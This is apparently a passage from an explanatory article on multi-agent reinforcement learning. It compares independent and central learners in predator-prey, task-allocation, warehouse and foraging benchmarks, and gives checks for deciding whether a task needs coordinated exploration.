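The number of steps grows a little faster than the number of agents. If each agent were rewarded only for its own contribution, six steps would be enough for a team of any size, because every agent could try each of its actions once while the others did the same.

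Real rewards are seldom exact sums, but separate exploration still works when the interaction between actions is small. Suppose the reward also includes a term between −c and c that depends on the whole joint action. This term can change the difference between two actions' averages by at most 2c, so an agent still identifies its best action if Δ is greater than 2c. In the penalty game with k = −100, by contrast, the payoff depends almost entirely on how the two actions combine, and separate averages can lead both agents to choose the wrong action.

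### Central learning in a predator-prey game

Atif and Atif tested whether a team benefits from learning joint actions when its members can succeed alone. In their game, played on a small and a larger grid, either of two predators could capture a prey by itself. A predator earned 100 for a capture and lost 5 per step, with small extra rewards for getting closer to prey. An episode ended after two captures or 200 steps.

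One predator-prey study compared independent Q-learning with a central version that used one table of joint action values per team. To choose a move, each centrally trained agent averaged the table over its partner's five actions, much like the joint-action learners of Claus and Boutilier. The experiments covered all four pairings of the two methods between predators and prey, three speed settings and two stamina settings, with 10 random seeds for each combination.

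Centrally trained agents did worse than independent learners as both predators and prey. Each grid had 24 comparisons, one for each combination of role, opponent type and setting. Independent learners did significantly better in 22 on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. Centrally trained predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to finish an episode, and predators finished up to 24.4 steps sooner against centrally trained prey.

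Atif and Atif separated two causes of the difference between the methods on the small grid, with equal speeds and both teams using the same method. Giving each agent its team's total reward instead of its own lengthened episodes by 3.3 steps, and using a joint table added another 4.3. The first increase is consistent with teammates' rewards adding noise. But it doesn't measure that noise cleanly, because the prey's learning method changed too, and on the large grid the shared reward shortened episodes in five of six settings.

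In a further version, the predators took the top-rated joint action instead of averaging, and explored as a pair. With faster prey and unlimited stamina on the small grid, this cut capture time by 42% compared with ordinary central learning, from 40.8 steps to 23.7. It helped little or not at all in the other small-grid settings, and on the large grid it made captures 6 to 15% slower. In most cases there, the pair had never tried its top-rated joint action. Acting on the joint table seems to help only once the team has enough experience to fill it, although the researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

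They also measured teamwork separately from speed. They tested whether two predators captured more together than each would with a random partner, and whether they caught prey together or from opposite sides more often than random predators did. On the small grid, trained predators were often close together at a capture, but usually came from the same side. Only two of 24 combinations met the full definition of coordination, both with independently trained predators, and neither met it when the predators stopped making random moves. No combination met it on the large grid.

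The ranking on the large grid was sensitive to how independent learners broke ties between equally rated actions. When both teams used the same method, changing the tie-breaking rule reversed which method had shorter episodes in four of the six settings. The study also provides little evidence about tasks that require teamwork. Atif and Atif built a version in which a capture needs two predators, but did not run it.

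de Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025), in *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, did test games in which joint actions matter. They used versions of the climbing game with two to seven agents and two to eight actions each, so the largest had about 2.1 million joint actions. With enough training, a central PPO learner found the best one, while independent PPO tended to settle on a worse outcome. In a second game that tested only whether the agents could find a rare reward, the two explored about equally well. Central learning also held up on small foraging tasks, but learned slowly and used a lot of memory in warehouse and StarCraft tasks.

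### What total reward can hide

A team can score well without being well coordinated. In STAT, Cardei and colleagues also measured how often agents chose the same task, how many then had to wait, how widely the agents spread over tasks, and how many tasks they finished per step. They compared up to nine learning methods in nine set-ups, with five seeds each.

Independent Q-learning (IQL) came within about 6% of the best total reward in every set-up. But of the 121 pairs of methods whose rewards differed by at most 1%, 38 differed at least twofold in how many agents had to wait. In nine pairs, either waiting or the number of clashes differed at least fivefold.

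| Change in the task | Method | Total reward | Tasks finished per step | Agents made to wait per decision point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 agents to 9, with 25 tasks | IQL | 854 → 872 | 0.174 → 0.258 | 0.33 → 0.62 |
| | MAPPO | 846 → 908 | 0.174 → 0.265 | 0.11 → 0.24 |
| From 25 tasks to 100, with 5 agents | IQL | 854 → 6,106 | 0.174 → 0.203 | 0.33 → 0.15 |
| | MAPPO | 846 → 5,974 | 0.174 → 0.197 | 0.11 → 0.04 |

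With 80% more agents, the teams finished only about 50% more tasks per step, and clashes became more common. In a smaller set-up with 12 tasks, going from three agents to five lowered the total reward for four methods, including IQL and MAPPO, although the teams worked faster. Each agent reduces the reward by one point per step, so extra agents have to save enough time to offset that penalty. Adding tasks made clashes less frequent at each decision point because the agents had more to choose from.

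Cardei and colleagues also trained three methods with an extra penalty for clashes. The clash rate fell by 22% for a centralised method with factored values, 12% for QMIX and 4% for IQL, but the original task reward changed by less than 0.4%. Teams can therefore coordinate quite poorly in STAT and still earn a high reward, which helps explain why independent learners score well. A central learner that listed every joint action was practical only with three agents. With five agents and 12 tasks, it would need 15^5 = 759,375 outputs.

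### Where the reward comes too late

In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, each robot has five actions. The robots must find a requested shelf, carry it to a workstation and return it. They receive no reward until they complete a delivery. Cardei and colleagues trained teams of robots with PPO for 40 million steps and counted deliveries in 500-step episodes.

| Warehouse | Joint actions | IPPO deliveries | MAPPO deliveries |
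|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | 25 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Tiny, 4 robots | 625 | 18.5 | 4.7 |
| Small, 4 robots | 625 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

Results varied widely between seeds, but the last two rows are still worth comparing. Both have the same number of joint actions, yet IPPO made about 85% fewer deliveries in the larger warehouse, and MAPPO made almost none there. IPPO also made more deliveries with four robots than with two, even though there were 25 times as many joint actions.

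The warehouse is hard mainly because even one robot needs a long sequence of correct actions. If a delivery required 20 exact choices, each among five actions, a robot acting at random would succeed about once in 10^14 attempts. Real deliveries allow many routes, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with the length of the task rather than the size of the team. Coordinating the robots' random choices would not remove this difficulty.

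Level-Based Foraging can require agents to travel a long way to a food item and then act together to collect it. Every agent and item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their combined levels at least equal the item's. In versions with forced cooperation, every agent must take part. If four agents beside an item each choose uniformly among six actions, all four load together once in 1,296 steps on average. If they have instead learned not to load, and explore with ε = 0.1, this happens about once in 13 million steps.

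The returns reported by Cardei and colleagues show that forced cooperation between two agents can be quite manageable. A return of 1 means the team collected everything.

| Foraging task | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, cooperation forced, full view | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 2 agents, cooperation forced, limited view | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 3 agents, cooperation not always forced, full view | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
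| 3 agents, cooperation not always forced, limited view | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

IQL nearly solved both two-agent tasks but did badly with three agents and a full view, where IPPO succeeded. Since both algorithms learn independently, separate exploration alone can't explain the failure. IQL did better with a limited view, which suggests that the larger input made learning harder. Separate exploration does fail on harder tasks. In the four-agent boulder task, where all agents must push together, no standard algorithm earned a positive return without the EMAX exploration method.

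### Checking a new task

Before choosing a complicated method, a designer can find out with little compute which kind of task is at hand by running random agents and counting how often they receive any useful reward. If 3,000 random episodes contain none, the chance of a useful reward per episode is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Independent learners will then have little to learn from, however many joint actions there are.

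If the team receives rewards but stops improving, the designer can freeze all but one agent and train that one for a while. If it finds a better policy, the coordination order is one, and separate exploration can still make progress. This check has to cover whole episodes, because a warehouse robot may need to change many actions before its reward improves. If no agent can improve alone, the team is at or near an equilibrium.

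It also helps to compare an action's average reward when teammates act randomly with its average when they are scripted to do their part. In the lifting task with a small penalty for failure, "lift" looks worst with random teammates and best with scripted ones. When the ranking reverses, more training with separate exploration may only reinforce the agents' avoidance of lifting.
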